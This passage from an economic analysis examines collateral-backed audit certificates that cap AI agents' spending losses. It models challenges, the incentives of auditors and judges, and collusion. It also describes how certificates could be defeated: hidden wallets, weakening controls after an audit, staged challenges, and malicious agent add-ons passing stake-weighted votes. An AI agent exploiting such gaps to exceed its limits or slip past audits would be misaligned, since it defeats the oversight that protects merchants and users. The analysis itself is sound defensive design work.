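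Under the loss rule, auditors can also escape a penalty by luck. If a spending cap never worked but only one agent in 50 would overspend during the life of a certificate, the exposure probability *q* is at most 2%. Deterring an auditor from skipping $10,000 of testing would then require it to have at least $500,000 at risk.

A loss above the limit doesn't prove that a certificate was wrong, because Bound's limit assumes that the hard limits hold. If a thief steals the key to the spending contract and drains $200,000, the certificate remains true as worded. A judge has to look at the certificate's other statements, such as how much the reserve holds, whether the developer can create the reserve's currency, and which constraints the agent can influence.

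Bound mostly follows the fact rule, since the auditor's signature covers only the day of signing. The auditor also publishes a full report, which Bound stores on a network where nobody can alter it unnoticed. In the example, the report would show no connection to the finance agent, but it would look the same if the auditor had overlooked an existing connection. A configuration file that the developer signs on the day of the audit would be better evidence.

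Software can also prevent the dispute by blocking anything that has changed since the audit. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system for auditing "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and tools for AI agents. SIGIL records a digital fingerprint of each approved add-on, and the AI provider's software won't load a version that doesn't match. In a test, it blocked all 250 altered add-ons. A similar check on the purchasing agent would catch a new tool, but not a change in another agent, such as the finance agent starting to accept the purchasing agent's invoices.

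### How a challenge works under Bound

Under Bound's rules, a C2 certificate can be challenged during its 60 days of validity and the 14-day grace period. The challenger deposits at least $200 and gets it back with a reward if the challenge succeeds. If the challenge fails, the system destroys the deposit. Bound sorts challenges by how much judgement they need.

A contract settles allegations that it can check on the ledger, such as that a reserve has dropped below the stated amount. But a reserve also drops when it pays a claim, as it is supposed to. If the contract checks only the current balance, the auditor forfeits its stake for something that happened after it signed. The ledger keeps past balances, so the contract could check the balance on the day of signing instead.

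An expert panel rules on claims that a hard limit has a weakness, for example that the purchasing agent can reach the finance agent's wallet. If the judges receive half of a forfeited stake, as Bound's competition pitch proposes, they would earn $750 from a $1,500 stake by ruling against the auditor and nothing by ruling for it. That would make wrongful forfeitures more likely, and paying the judges a fixed fee would avoid the problem.

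A complaint that the auditor's methods were inadequate is only advisory, so the auditor can't lose its stake over it. This protects auditors from constant second-guessing, but it also means that an auditor that signs for a cap without testing it loses nothing if the cap happens to work. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Bound's penalty of 50–100% of the stake for negligent omissions, because a panel can hardly decide whether an omission was negligent without judging the auditor's methods.

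Challenges can be filed until 14 days after a certificate expires, but the developer may be able to make this grace period start early. In Bound's lifecycle, the deposits are unlocked once the certificate has ended and the 14-day grace period has passed, and a developer can end a certificate at any time by revoking it. If a developer revoked one a week after publication, challengers would have three weeks in total instead of ten and a half. Counting the 14 days from the original expiry date would prevent this.

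### What a challenger earns

A successful challenger receives $450 of the forfeited $1,500 stake, while $750 goes to the counterparties' pool and the system destroys the remaining $300. An unsuccessful challenger loses $200, so a challenge is worth filing only if its chance of success is above 31%, even if the evidence costs nothing. A specialist who charges $150 an hour and is 80% sure of winning can expect to gain $320, which covers about two hours of work. Most certificates will presumably have no provable fault. If one in 20 does, the specialist can afford to spend only $16, or about six minutes, checking each certificate.

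Bound expects a professional firm watching more than 200 certificates to win at most 15 times a year. At $450 per win, the firm would need 111 wins a year to cover even Bound's lowest estimate of its infrastructure costs. Bound acknowledges that margins are thin and suggests that such firms also sell monitoring to insurers and platforms.

The sample certificate in Bound's schema would make searching for false certificates more attractive. Its stake is $25,000 against a $50,000 limit, or 50%, which is ten times the maximum percentage Bound sets for its class. The challenger's share would be $7,500, so the specialist could spend about two hours on each certificate. That is enough time to read an audit report and try an obvious attack, but not to map an agent's permissions.

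At $1,500, most people who search will have another reason to do so. An insurer may want to avoid paying a $50,000 claim, a competing developer may want the agent's customers, and a researcher may want publicity. A merchant who has already lost money through the agent doesn't need to search. If most challenges come from such merchants, the fact rule has the same weakness as the loss rule, because a false certificate that hasn't yet hurt anyone is unlikely to be exposed.

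Someone who finds a way around a spending cap can use it to steal instead of reporting it. Even one day's theft at the certified limit would bring in $50,000, more than a hundred times the reward.

### Misbehaviour without an agreed proof

Some blockchains confiscate the deposits of computers that break their rules. If a computer signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, the two signatures prove the offence. Hu and Chen object that agents' misbehaviour seldom leaves such proof, because their tasks vary, the records are private, and people's instructions are often ambiguous. Suppose a manager tells the purchasing agent to get good chairs quickly, and the agent pays twice the usual price. The developer may dispute the manager's claim that the agent failed, arguing that it followed its instructions.

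A loss certificate avoids much of this problem because it describes what the agent can do, not whether it behaves well. There is a definite answer to whether the contract lets a payment of $10,001 through, but other statements are less clear. Bound's own documents are inconsistent about whether an agent can influence human approvers, so the members of an expert panel could easily disagree about it.

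In Hu and Chen's scheme, a user claims a loss and the insurer pays or refuses. A user who still disagrees posts a bond, which the insurer has to match before the dispute goes to a judge. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the judge. The paper's proof that users will pursue only valid claims assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

That assumption matters most for small claims. Suppose a user has lost $500, each bond is $200 and the judge charges $15,000. Compared with giving up, winning gains the user $700 and losing costs $15,200. A user with a valid claim should therefore give up if the judge is wrong more than 4.4% of the time.

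### Rulings by majority vote

If no proof settles whether a certificate was false, a system can decide by vote. In SIGIL, at least five auditors deposit stakes, examine an add-on by any method they like, and vote "safe" or "unsafe" or abstain. SIGIL weights each vote by the auditor's reputation score, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. It approves the add-on if "safe" receives at least 60% of the weighted vote. Auditors who voted with the outcome earn a reward, and those who voted against it forfeit twice the base reward.

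Shen and colleagues analyse one round as a game between a developer and an auditor. In the table, *R* is the auditor's reward, *S* the amount forfeited, *B* a bribe, *C* the developer's fee for submitting the add-on, and *U* what the developer gains from approval.

| Add-on | Auditor votes truthfully | Auditor votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Developer: *U* − *C*; auditor: *R* | Developer: *U* − *C*; auditor: −*S* |
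| Malicious | Developer: −*C*; auditor: *R* | Developer: −*C* − *B*; auditor: *B* − *S* |

The paper assumes that the bribe is smaller than *S*, so truthful voting pays more in both rows. It also assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so the majority is always right. If those 19 all miss the same malicious instruction, the one auditor who spots it forfeits *S*, and would have earned *R* by missing it too.

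Let *m* be the chance that the majority will vote "safe". An auditor who votes "safe" expects to gain *mR* − (1 − *m*)*S*, and one who votes "unsafe" expects to gain (1 − *m*)*R* − *mS*. Voting "safe" therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever *m* is above one half. Neither formula includes whether the add-on is safe, so its safety affects the auditor's best vote only by changing how the others are likely to vote.

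The paper also simulates 600 rounds with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, drawing five of the 20 for each round. Each auditor starts with 100 credits. Fully honest auditors finish with 189, and those who are right 80% of the time finish with 148. Malicious auditors who vote correctly only 30% of the time lose all their credits, while stealthier ones who cheat in half their rounds finish with 35.

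These results depend on honest auditors holding most of the reputation on the five-member panel, which may not happen even if they hold most of it among all 20 auditors. A random draw includes three or more malicious auditors about 7% of the time, and with equal reputations three votes are enough to approve a malicious add-on. Weighting votes by reputation makes such approvals much less likely over time, since the malicious auditors' scores collapse. It also limits attackers who create new identities. In a separate test in which 40% of auditors were malicious, the panel approved 0.84% of malicious add-ons when newcomers started at a tenth of the maximum reputation.

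The same weighting puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. SIGIL pays rewards in proportion to reputation but doesn't reduce the amount an auditor forfeits for being on the losing side, so a new auditor has to be on the winning side more than 95% of the time to break even. The simulation instead paid everyone the full reward. Under SIGIL's actual rule, an auditor who is right 80% of the time needs a reputation of 500 to avoid losing money, and auditors with that accuracy finished the simulation at 327. A newcomer who disagrees with established auditors therefore has a financial incentive to keep quiet.

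Voting can still improve accuracy. Shen and colleagues gave six auditing methods one vote each on 1,079 add-ons, and the combined verdict was right 97.6% of the time, versus 96.0% for the best single method. The combined verdict approved about 12 of the 779 malicious add-ons. Under SIGIL's payment rule, any auditor who had correctly flagged one of those 12 would have forfeited money for it.

SIGIL can correct such a mistake later. If new evidence leads to a second audit that reverses the first, the auditors who approved the add-on forfeit money. The person who brought the evidence receives 30% of it, the auditors who voted "unsafe" share 40%, and the system keeps the rest. Suppose four of five auditors approve a malicious add-on and the base reward is 1 credit. The dissenter loses 2 credits at once and gains 3.2 if the verdict is reversed. An auditor who goes along with the others earns 1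 credit at once and loses 2 if the verdict is reversed. Leaving reputation aside, an auditor who is certain that the add-on is malicious expects to earn more by saying so only if the chance of a reversal is above 58%.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for auditing AI reasoning, with votes weighted by stake. SIGIL leaves stake out of its vote weights because a rich attacker could otherwise buy the result. *TRUST* states that its verdicts remain correct with up to 30% hostile participants, but its accuracy in tests was 72.4%. Honest auditors can also be wrong, and a panel that made so many mistakes couldn't reasonably take anyone's stake.

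Sherlock, a company that audits blockchain programs, already pays judges partly for agreement. In its public audit contests, participants vote on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. They gain voting weight for correct judgements and lose it for incorrect ones. According to Sherlock's documentation, judges can see each other's votes as they arrive, which encourages copying, but the reward for choosing an outcome falls as more people choose it. A lead judge decides the most disputed 1–10% of cases. Bound could similarly have someone outside the vote review its panel's close rulings.

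### Sherlock's payout after the Euler theft

In March 2023, a thief took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service run by blockchain programs. Sherlock had examined Euler's code and covered it for up to $7 million. It agreed to a claim of $4.5 million, or 2.3% of the amount stolen, because another term tied the cover to the size of Sherlock's pool of capital. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock had paid $3.3 million of this by the day after the theft. Sherlock called this the first time an auditor in the industry had paid back millions for a missed flaw.

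According to OODA Loop, Sherlock also confirmed the cause of the theft, helped Euler submit the claim and then voted on it. UMA's *why defi needs decentralized cover and how optimistic oracles fit in* adds that Sherlock resolves payouts using UMA, a service whose token holders vote on disputed facts. Sherlock could strengthen its reputation for paying claims largely at the expense of outside investors with deposits in the pool, whereas an auditor that votes to pay out its own money is probably not biased in the client's favour. The investors earned interest and, as Sherlock explained to them, could lose up to half their money in a single payout.

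The payout was fast because it followed a loss rule, so nobody had to prove that an auditor had been careless or that a certificate was false. Under a fact rule with Bound's deadlines, the auditor would probably have kept its stake, because the flaw had been in the live program for eight months, more than three times as long as a Bound stake stays locked. A large reward for reporting such flaws hadn't led anyone to report this one. OODA Loop puts the reward at $1 million and The Block at $500,000, and even the smaller figure is over a thousand times what a Bound challenger would earn from a $1,500 stake.

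The loss then shrank as the thief returned more than $177 million within weeks, according to The Block's *Euler hacker returns $31 million, marking end to ‘recoverable funds’*. By then Nexus Mutual, a pool whose members vote on each other's claims, had paid about $2.4 million to Euler users and had to ask for it back. Eight of the nine recipients agreed to return the money and one refused, according to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*. Nexus Mutual had also agreed to cover a quarter of Sherlock's payout above the first $500,000. It rejected Sherlock's first claim because it didn't deduct that $500,000, and paid $1 million on the second.

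A loss rule therefore has to specify when to measure the loss. Waiting a few months would give a more accurate figure but delay compensation to victims. Bound couldn't fully reverse an early ruling, because it would already have destroyed a fifth of the stake.

DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%* reports that Sherlock's pool had about $3 million left to back $16.5 million of cover after the payout and a bad loan that cost depositors another $4 million. One depositor had lost around 70%. The depositors hadn't audited anything, so the case is weak evidence about whether a stake makes auditors more careful.

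Sherlock has since replaced the arrangement with optional cover called Shield, and its documentation lists a notice retiring the first two versions of its cover. Shield pays at most $500,000 and doesn't guarantee payment. The limit depends on the flaws found in the audit. Each medium-severity flaw counts as 1 point and each high-severity flaw as 5, with an adjustment for the type of audit. A score of zero allows cover of $500,000, and a score of 30 or more only $1,000. Offering less cover for higher scores makes sense if the flaws auditors find are a sign of others they missed. But careless audits also find few flaws, so clients who want more cover have a reason to prefer them.

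Sherlock now offers two appeals in disputes over rewards for people who report flaws. One of its employees rules first, and Sherlock acknowledges that the employee may be biased, since the company earns money only if the reward is paid. Either side can then pay $1,000 to appeal to a seven-member committee, which has a week to decide, and about $15,000 to appeal further to UMA. These fees are reasonable when the reward is $500,000, but a Bound challenger with $450 to gain would lose money even by winning the first appeal, unless the loser had to pay the fee.

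## Whether collateral encourages auditor and developer to collude

Suppose an auditor tests an agent's spending cap of $50,000 a day and finds that it doesn't work. Fixing the cap would cost the developer $40,000, so the developer offers the auditor money to sign the certificate anyway. The auditor's collateral is meant to make that offer too expensive. But once the auditor has signed, the collateral also gives it a reason to keep quiet about any fault it finds later.

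### The price of a false signature

The case for the stake as a deterrent has three premises. The auditor won't sign for less than it expects to lose, a larger stake raises that loss, and the developer won't pay more than the false certificate is worth to it. With an exposure probability of *q*, the auditor expects to lose *q*(*S* + *R*), where *S* is its stake and *R* its future income. Let *G* now stand for the developer's gain from the false certificate, and *D* for what the developer loses if someone exposes it. The developer will then pay at most *G* − *qD*, so a bribe that suits both exists when

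*G* > *q*(*S* + *R* + *D*)

The table assumes that *q* is 30%, *R* is $30,000 and *D* is $50,000. *D* consists of a $5,000 bond and $45,000 of lost business.

| Developer's gain | Stake | Least the auditor accepts | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $1,500 | $9,450 | $25,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $39,000 | $485,000 |

In the second row, the stake prevents the deal, as would any stake above $53,333. In the third, the certificate lets the developer sell to a large customer. The stake there is the most that Bound allows for a C2 certificate, but it would have to be about $1.6 million to make the bribe unaffordable.

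The developer could instead promise to repay the stake if the auditor forfeits it. In the second row, the auditor would then accept $9,000 now, but the developer would pay another $18,000 later on average, for the same total of $27,000. Whether the bribe is worthwhile therefore depends on the combined gains and losses of the two. The promise does make it easier to bribe an auditor that can't afford to lose $60,000 and would refuse a bribe that covers only its average loss. No court would enforce such a promise, but a blockchain contract could hold the money and release it automatically when the stake is forfeited.

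The audit fee drops out of the condition. An auditor acting alone risks losing the fee, but Bound returns it to the developer after a successful challenge, so the two together do not lose it.

Bound lists seven conditions under which honest participation is the only Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone, but an auditor and a developer may still gain by changing theirs together. Bound's defences against such collusion include rewards for challengers, which can raise *q*. Bound also limits each auditor's share of the market, which reduces the damage one corrupt auditor can do but doesn't make any single bribe less profitable.

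### What the developer stands to lose

The developer's own loss may do more to prevent bribery than the auditor's stake. In Bound's game-theoretic analysis, a dishonest developer loses its bond, its reserve and its access to customers. If the developer does lose its $150,000 reserve, the auditor and developer's combined expected loss is about $69,000, which exceeds a $40,000 gain from collusion even with a $1,500 stake. However, the settlement rules in Bound's lifecycle mention only the auditor's stake, the fee and the certificate. If the developer keeps both its bond and its reserve, the expected loss falls to about $23,000, and collusion becomes profitable.

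*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about shareholders who hire an auditor to check on a manager. In its model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer, so the harshest punishment isn't best. This holds even if audits cost nothing, punishments have no upper limit and nobody is averse to risk.

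A heavy penalty for exposure can discourage the developer from bribing the auditor before a loss certificate is issued but encourage bribery afterwards. If the auditor refuses to sign, the developer loses only the business that the certificate would have brought, whereas offering a bribe would risk the penalty. Once the certificate is issued, an honest report from the auditor could itself trigger the penalty, so the developer would pay to prevent that report.

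A heavier penalty for the auditor can also have side effects. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) analyses an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes. Raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution because the factory and the inspector both adjust to it. For example, an inspector with less hope of a bribe has less reason to look for pollution. The paper still concludes that society should eliminate bribery, because it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors. An auditor likewise needs a reward other than bribes for finding faults, or a large stake may lead it to find fewer.

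### Collusion without a payment

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) credits Jean Tirole with the first model of bribes between a supervisor and the person supervised, in 1986. In the usual version, the supervisor learns the truth and takes money to misreport it. Auditors and developers can help each other in several less conspicuous ways.

| Form | When it happens | What the auditor does | What happens to the stake |
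|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Before signing | Signs a statement it knows to be false | At risk |
| Leniency | During the audit | Accepts doubtful answers to keep the client | At risk if the answers are wrong |
| Narrow scope | Before testing | Agrees to leave some routes out | Safe, since the signed statements are true |
| Cover-up | After signing | Keeps quiet about a fault it discovers | Safe as long as nobody else finds out |

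An auditor may be lenient to keep a client even if the developer never asks it to, and a prosecutor would then find no bribe. A client that renews every 60 days at an average fee of $20,000 pays about $120,000 a year, roughly $47,000 of it profit at Bound's projected margin. Suppose the auditor expects to lose the client if its report is strict, and exposure would cost it the $1,500 stake, a $20,000 fee and $30,000 of future income. A year of leniency is then profitable unless *q* is above about 48%. For an established auditor with $200,000 of future income to lose, the threshold is about 18%.

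A larger stake makes the problem worse when the certificate's scope is narrow. Bound lets an auditor sign for the spending contracts alone, which the auditor and developer may both prefer if the finance agent's wallet is the weak point. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model by letting the person supervised pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. It finds that an employer can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing a spending cap probably meets that condition, but mapping an agent's permissions doesn't, so the two sides are most likely to agree to skip the mapping. A fixed minimum scope for each class of certificate would prevent some of these agreements, as would a prominent list of the routes that nobody tested.

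### Keeping quiet after signing

An auditor that signed a certificate in good faith may later discover that the loss limit never worked. The auditor and the developer then both gain from staying silent, and they can do so without paying each other or even discussing it.

Let *L* be everything the auditor would lose. If it gets no credit for reporting the fault, it loses *L* for certain by reporting and with probability *q* by keeping quiet. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost whatever the size of the stake, and at a *q* of 10%, each extra $1,000 of stake adds $900 to the saving. An additional penalty for concealment would have to be at least *L*(1 − *q*)/*q* to reverse this. At the same *q*, that is nine times *L*, or about $460,000 for an auditor with $51,500 to lose.

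Renewals can make an auditor less willing to admit an earlier mistake. In Bound's timeline, a renewal audit begins on day 75, and the auditor gets its first stake back on day 96. If the auditor finds its mistake on day 76, refusing to renew could alert challengers while they still have almost three weeks to act. Renewing avoids alerting them, but the auditor then knowingly issues a false certificate and puts a second stake behind it. The auditor may also fail to notice the mistake, because renewal audits under Bound re-examine only the parts that have changed. Hiring a different auditor for the renewal would solve the first problem, and doing a full audit every few renewals would solve the second.

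An auditor that keeps a fault secret from the public might still tell the developer to fix the cap, which would protect everyone who deals with the agent afterwards. But merchants who have already lost money won't learn why, and other developers with the same faulty contract won't be warned.

### Whether a larger stake can weaken deterrence

If auditors with more at stake hide failures better, *q* depends on *S*. The expected forfeiture is then *q*(*S*)·*S*, and its rate of change as the stake grows is

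*q* + *S* × d*q*/d*S*

This is positive only if *q* falls by a smaller proportion than *S* rises. With a stake of $30,000 and *q* at 30%, the expected forfeiture is $9,000. Doubling the stake to $60,000 raises the expected forfeiture to $12,000 if *q* falls to 20%, but lowers it to $7,200 if *q* falls to 12%.

The test for the pair is stricter, because *q* also multiplies the reputation and business that the two would lose. With the earlier $80,000 of other losses, doubling the stake to $60,000 raises the total at risk by 27%, from $110,000 to $140,000. If *q* falls from 30% to 20%, the pair's expected loss falls from $33,000 to $28,000, even though the expected forfeiture rises. Doubling Bound's $1,500 stake increases the total by less than 2%, so a fall in *q* from 30% to 29% would cancel the benefit.

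How far *q* can fall depends on how much control the auditor and developer have over it. An auditor can withhold its test records, decline to answer a challenger's questions or help the developer explain away a suspicious payment, but it can't stop a bot from reading the balance of a reserve. A larger stake also raises the reward for challengers, which increases *q*. Nobody can yet measure which effect is greater for loss certificates. For failures that anyone can see on the ledger, the stake probably deters misconduct more than it encourages concealment. Concealment is a much more serious concern for a gap between two agents' permissions that only the auditor and developer know about.

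### Staging a challenge

Returning the audit fee to the developer also creates an opportunity for fraud against the auditor. In Bound's timeline, the certificate expires on day 82, but the fee stays in escrow until day 96. A developer can use the certificate for its full 60 days and then have a friend challenge it in the last two weeks, when losing the certificate no longer matters. If the fee is *F* and the developer's bond is *B*, a successful challenge brings the developer and its friend

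*F* + 0.3*S* − *B*

if the developer forfeits the bond, and *F* + 0.3*S* if it doesn't. The table shows how each group would fare compared with no challenge, using a $20,000 fee and a $1,500 stake. The friend gets its $200 deposit back.

| Who cooperates | Developer keeps its bond | Developer loses a $5,000 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and challenger | +$20,450 | +$15,450 |
| Auditor and challenger | −$21,050 | −$21,050 |
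| Developer, auditor and challenger | −$1,050 | −$6,050 |

The friend's deposit is so small compared with the fee that the challenge would be worth filing even if it had only about a 1% chance of success, whether or not the developer loses its bond.

The developer also has good ways to win. It could hide a second wallet from the auditor and tell its friend where to look, which would make the certificate false from the day it was signed. It could also weaken a control after the audit. The auditor's signature covers only the day of the audit, but Bound's account of payments describes a successful challenge as proof that the controls have "degraded", which could include later changes. Another friend could also make a false claim on the reserve. If the developer approved it, the group would keep the money, and the lower balance could trigger an automatic ruling against the auditor.

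Bound's safeguard against such schemes is to destroy 20% of the forfeited stake. This doesn't help, because the $300 destroyed belongs to the auditor and the developer still gets the full $20,000 fee back. Even destroying the entire stake would leave the developer $20,000 better off.

A larger bond would make the scheme unprofitable, but it would have to exceed $20,450, or 41% of the $50,000 limit, instead of the 5–10% that Bound proposes. Seizing the $150,000 reserve would too, if the system did that. The cheaper solution is to pay the fee to neither the developer nor the challenger after a successful challenge. It could go to merchants who lost money through the agent, as long as someone checks that they aren't also working with the developer. A corrupt pair would then lose the fee as well, which would raise their expected loss from *q*(*S* + *R* + *D*) to *q*(*S* + *F* + *R* + *D*).

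Until then, a developer that knows of a fault can also threaten the auditor with a challenge. An auditor that could lose its collateral, its fee and some of its clients might agree to a discount or to a less strict audit next time. The more collateral the auditor has at risk, the more it would give up to avoid the challenge.

An auditor has much less reason to stage a challenge against itself. It would lose its $1,500 stake and its $20,000 fee and recover only $450 through the challenger. Even if none of the stake were destroyed, it would recover at most $300 more, so losing the fee is the main deterrent. But an auditor that expects someone else to expose it soon can have a friend file first. That reduces its loss on the stake to $1,050 and takes the reward away from the person who did the work. The stake is then worth only 70% of its face value as a deterrent, and less if the auditor's friends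 also collect from the counterparties' pool.

### Rewards and leniency for reporting

The most direct way to stop an auditor from taking a bribe is to offer a larger reward for refusing it. In the first example, the developer would pay up to $25,000, so a slightly larger reward would be enough. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) points out that this means rewarding honest auditors too, because nobody can tell them apart from dishonest ones. If one auditor in ten would take the bribe, preventing one false certificate would require ten rewards and cost about $250,000. Tolerating some collusion may be cheaper, but each dishonest auditor then makes certificates less effective at deterring careless developers.

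Leniency costs less because it lets the auditor keep its own money. If an auditor that reports its own mistake loses a share *s* of *L*, it does better by reporting than by staying silent when *s* is less than *q*. If *q* is 10%, reporting is better only if the auditor keeps more than 90% of *L*, so returning half the stake to auditors that confess would achieve very little.

The protocol also cannot control the largest part of the loss, which is the auditor's future income. Suppose an established auditor has $21,500 in stake and fee and $200,000 in future income. Silence costs it $22,150 on average when *q* is 10%. If confessing drives away a fifth of its future business, it loses $40,000 even if it keeps the stake and fee, so it will stay quiet. If clients respect the confession and it loses only a twentieth of that business, or $10,000, it will report. Publishing how auditors discovered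 their mistakes, as well as how many certificates were overturned, might help clients give auditors credit for confessing.

Offering leniency only to the first to report gives each side a reason to distrust the other. If the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will confess first, and an independent 10% chance that an outsider will find the fault, staying silent carries a 37% chance of exposure. Reporting is then worthwhile even if the auditor loses a third of *L* by doing so. But a developer shouldn't receive full leniency, or it could profit from a false certificate for 60 days, confess first and leave the auditor with the loss.

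*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this tactic post-collusion reporting. Its design is for robots and other AI agents that work together physically. Each agent leaves a deposit when it joins, and anyone who reports collusion earns a reward funded by such deposits. The reporter must also put down a deposit and loses it if the accusation proves false. In simulations and tests with physical agents, groups using this design performed nearly as well as groups with no collusion.

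The design also covers colluders who might demand a deposit from each other as proof of loyalty, which anyone who reports the group loses. If a developer and an auditor each put down a $50,000 deposit, neither would gain by reporting the other for a $450 reward, or even a $40,000 one. Liu and colleagues protect people who report by using a signature that proves membership of a group without revealing which member signed. That works for a group of robots but not for a developer and its auditor, because when only two parties know a secret, each can tell who revealed it. Anonymous reporting is more promising for their employees, since several engineers may know that a cap never worked and none of them gets the stake back by keeping quiet.

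### A second auditor

If one auditor can be bribed, a merchant or platform could hire two to check each other. Kofman and Lawarree model this arrangement as a prisoner's dilemma. Both auditors learn the truth without effort and obtain evidence for it, and the developer can bribe each of them. If their reports differ, the auditor who presents evidence earns a reward and the other pays a penalty.

A developer that would gain $40,000 can offer each auditor at most $20,000. Suppose the reward and the penalty are both $25,000.

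| | Second auditor reports the fault | Second auditor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor reports the fault | Both: $0 | First: +$25,000; second: −$5,000 |
| First auditor hides it | First: −$5,000; second: +$25,000 | Both: +$20,000 |

Each auditor does better by reporting the fault, whatever the other does. The penalty and the reward only have to exceed the bribe, so this arrangement is far more effective than a single stake. But the reward must stay below the developer's gain. Otherwise the developer and one auditor could arrange a false report to share the reward for uncovering it, much like a staged challenge.

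Kofman and Lawarree note that the auditors must not be able to talk to each other and that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. Both are problems in a small market, and Bound's 20% limit on market share would allow a market of just five auditors, who would deal with each other repeatedly. Bound also suggests that auditors agree to monitor each other, but they could easily end up agreeing not to scrutinize each other.

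Under a proposal for Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, approved auditors would post bonds and rate providers on a five-level scale. If their ratings of a provider differed by more than one level, the system would cancel the conflicting ratings and freeze bonds. This would make disagreement visible, but an honest auditor that contradicted a bribed one might have its own bond frozen too. Without a reward for proving its case, an auditor's safest choice would be to give the rating that everyone expects.

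### Re-audits at random

Repeating only a random sample of audits is cheaper. In the first row of the bribery table, the pair has $81,500 at risk and gains $40,000, so *q* must reach 49% to stop them. If other checks already give a *q* of 30% and a repeat audit catches 90% of the false certificates they miss, repeating about 30% of audits would raise *q* to 49%. For the developer with $500,000 to gain, repeating every audit wouldn't be enough unless the pair also had much more to lose.

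This assumes that the second auditor is honest. In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but can collude, while external auditors are expensive but don't collude. The best contract may then include random external audits. For loss certificates, a group of merchants could pay for an external auditor that takes no work from developers.

If every available auditor might take a bribe, random second audits can fail to prevent bribery however harsh the penalty is. Suppose a developer has $40,000 to gain, the chance of a second audit is 25%, and the reward is $40,000, the most that the prisoner's dilemma model allows. The auditors don't know whether they are first or second. If each expects the other to take a bribe, either will accept anything over $8,000, and the developer can afford up to $32,000 each. The penalty doesn't affect these amounts, because nobody gets caught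 when both accept. Everyone could also behave honestly if the penalty were high enough, but the developer and both auditors are better off with the bribes.

As a remedy, Kofman and Lawarree propose telling the second auditor that it is second, but only some of the time, and never telling the developer when. An auditor that knows it is second also knows that the first took a bribe, so it can claim the reward with certainty and will demand a larger bribe than the developer can afford. If the reward is $36,000 and the second auditor is informed half the time, the penalty must exceed $84,000 when half of all audits are repeated and $244,000 when a quarter are.

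Bound would have trouble using this method because it publishes certificates with the auditor's signature. An auditor asked to repeat an audit could look up the first certificate, so it would always know it was the second auditor. In the model, a developer can then bribe both auditors unless the reward exceeds the developer's gain. To avoid this, the repeat audit would have to take place before the certificate is published, or on a disguised copy of the agent.

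Checking the auditors' evidence instead of trusting their opinions avoids much of this. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) studies Shelby, a storage network in which companies hold pieces of customers' data and audit one another. One of the three researchers works on Shelby. If the system trusts audit reports, auditors have no reason to check the data, because they are rewarded for reporting a pass. The only stable outcome without random strategies is then that nobody stores any data or performs any audits, and everyone reports that every audit passed.

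Shelby prevents this by randomly selecting some reported passes and requiring the auditor to produce the cryptographic proof it should have received. The ledger checks the proof, and an auditor that can't supply one loses money. Suitable rewards and penalties make it worthwhile both to store the data and to audit it honestly. Crystal and colleagues show that this also holds against groups of up to half the companies, provided that members can't commit to helping each other during audits. If they can, each auditor should have to submit a digital fingerprint of the evidence with its report, so that it can't report a pass first and obtain the evidence afterwards.

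An auditor of AI agents could do the same with its test records. It would publish a fingerprint of the complete records when it signed the certificate, and an outsider would later ask to see a few tests chosen at random. If the auditor claimed to have sent a $50,001 payment to the spending contract, the ledger of a test network should show the attempt. This would expose an auditor that had skipped a test it claimed to have run, but not one that had agreed with the developer not to look at the finance agent, since there would be no record to request.

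### Reports that bypass the auditor

A loss is much harder to cover up if others can learn of it without relying on the people who want to hide it. The developer usually hears about a loss first, from the merchant that suffered it, and can offer to repay the merchant in full in return for silence. A merchant that has just recovered $20,000 has little reason to file a challenge for $450. Payments from the reserve appear on the public ledger, so a developer hiding a loss would pay from its own bank account.

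Certificates could require that every claim go to the developer and a public register at the same time, and make a private settlement invalid unless the register has a copy. Payment providers and the operators of the spending contracts could also report unusual losses directly. The register would only need to give challengers, insurers and other merchants enough detail to start asking questions, without stating who was at fault. Competitors might file false claims, but requiring a small deposit and proof of a transaction with the agent would discourage most of them.

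Direct reporting also changes the effect of a larger stake. Suppose outsiders' reports alone expose 25% of false certificates. The auditor then can't push *q* below 25% by keeping quiet, however much it has at risk, and it is better off confessing if it can keep more than three-quarters of *L*. But the register can record only losses that somebody has noticed. If a spending cap doesn't work but no fraudster has yet tried to exceed it, there are no claims to record, and the auditor and the developer may still be the only ones who know about the flaw.

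## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Bound's rules, the developer picks its auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor known for finding faults may struggle to find clients. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 of these plants. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules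 and 240 to the old ones.

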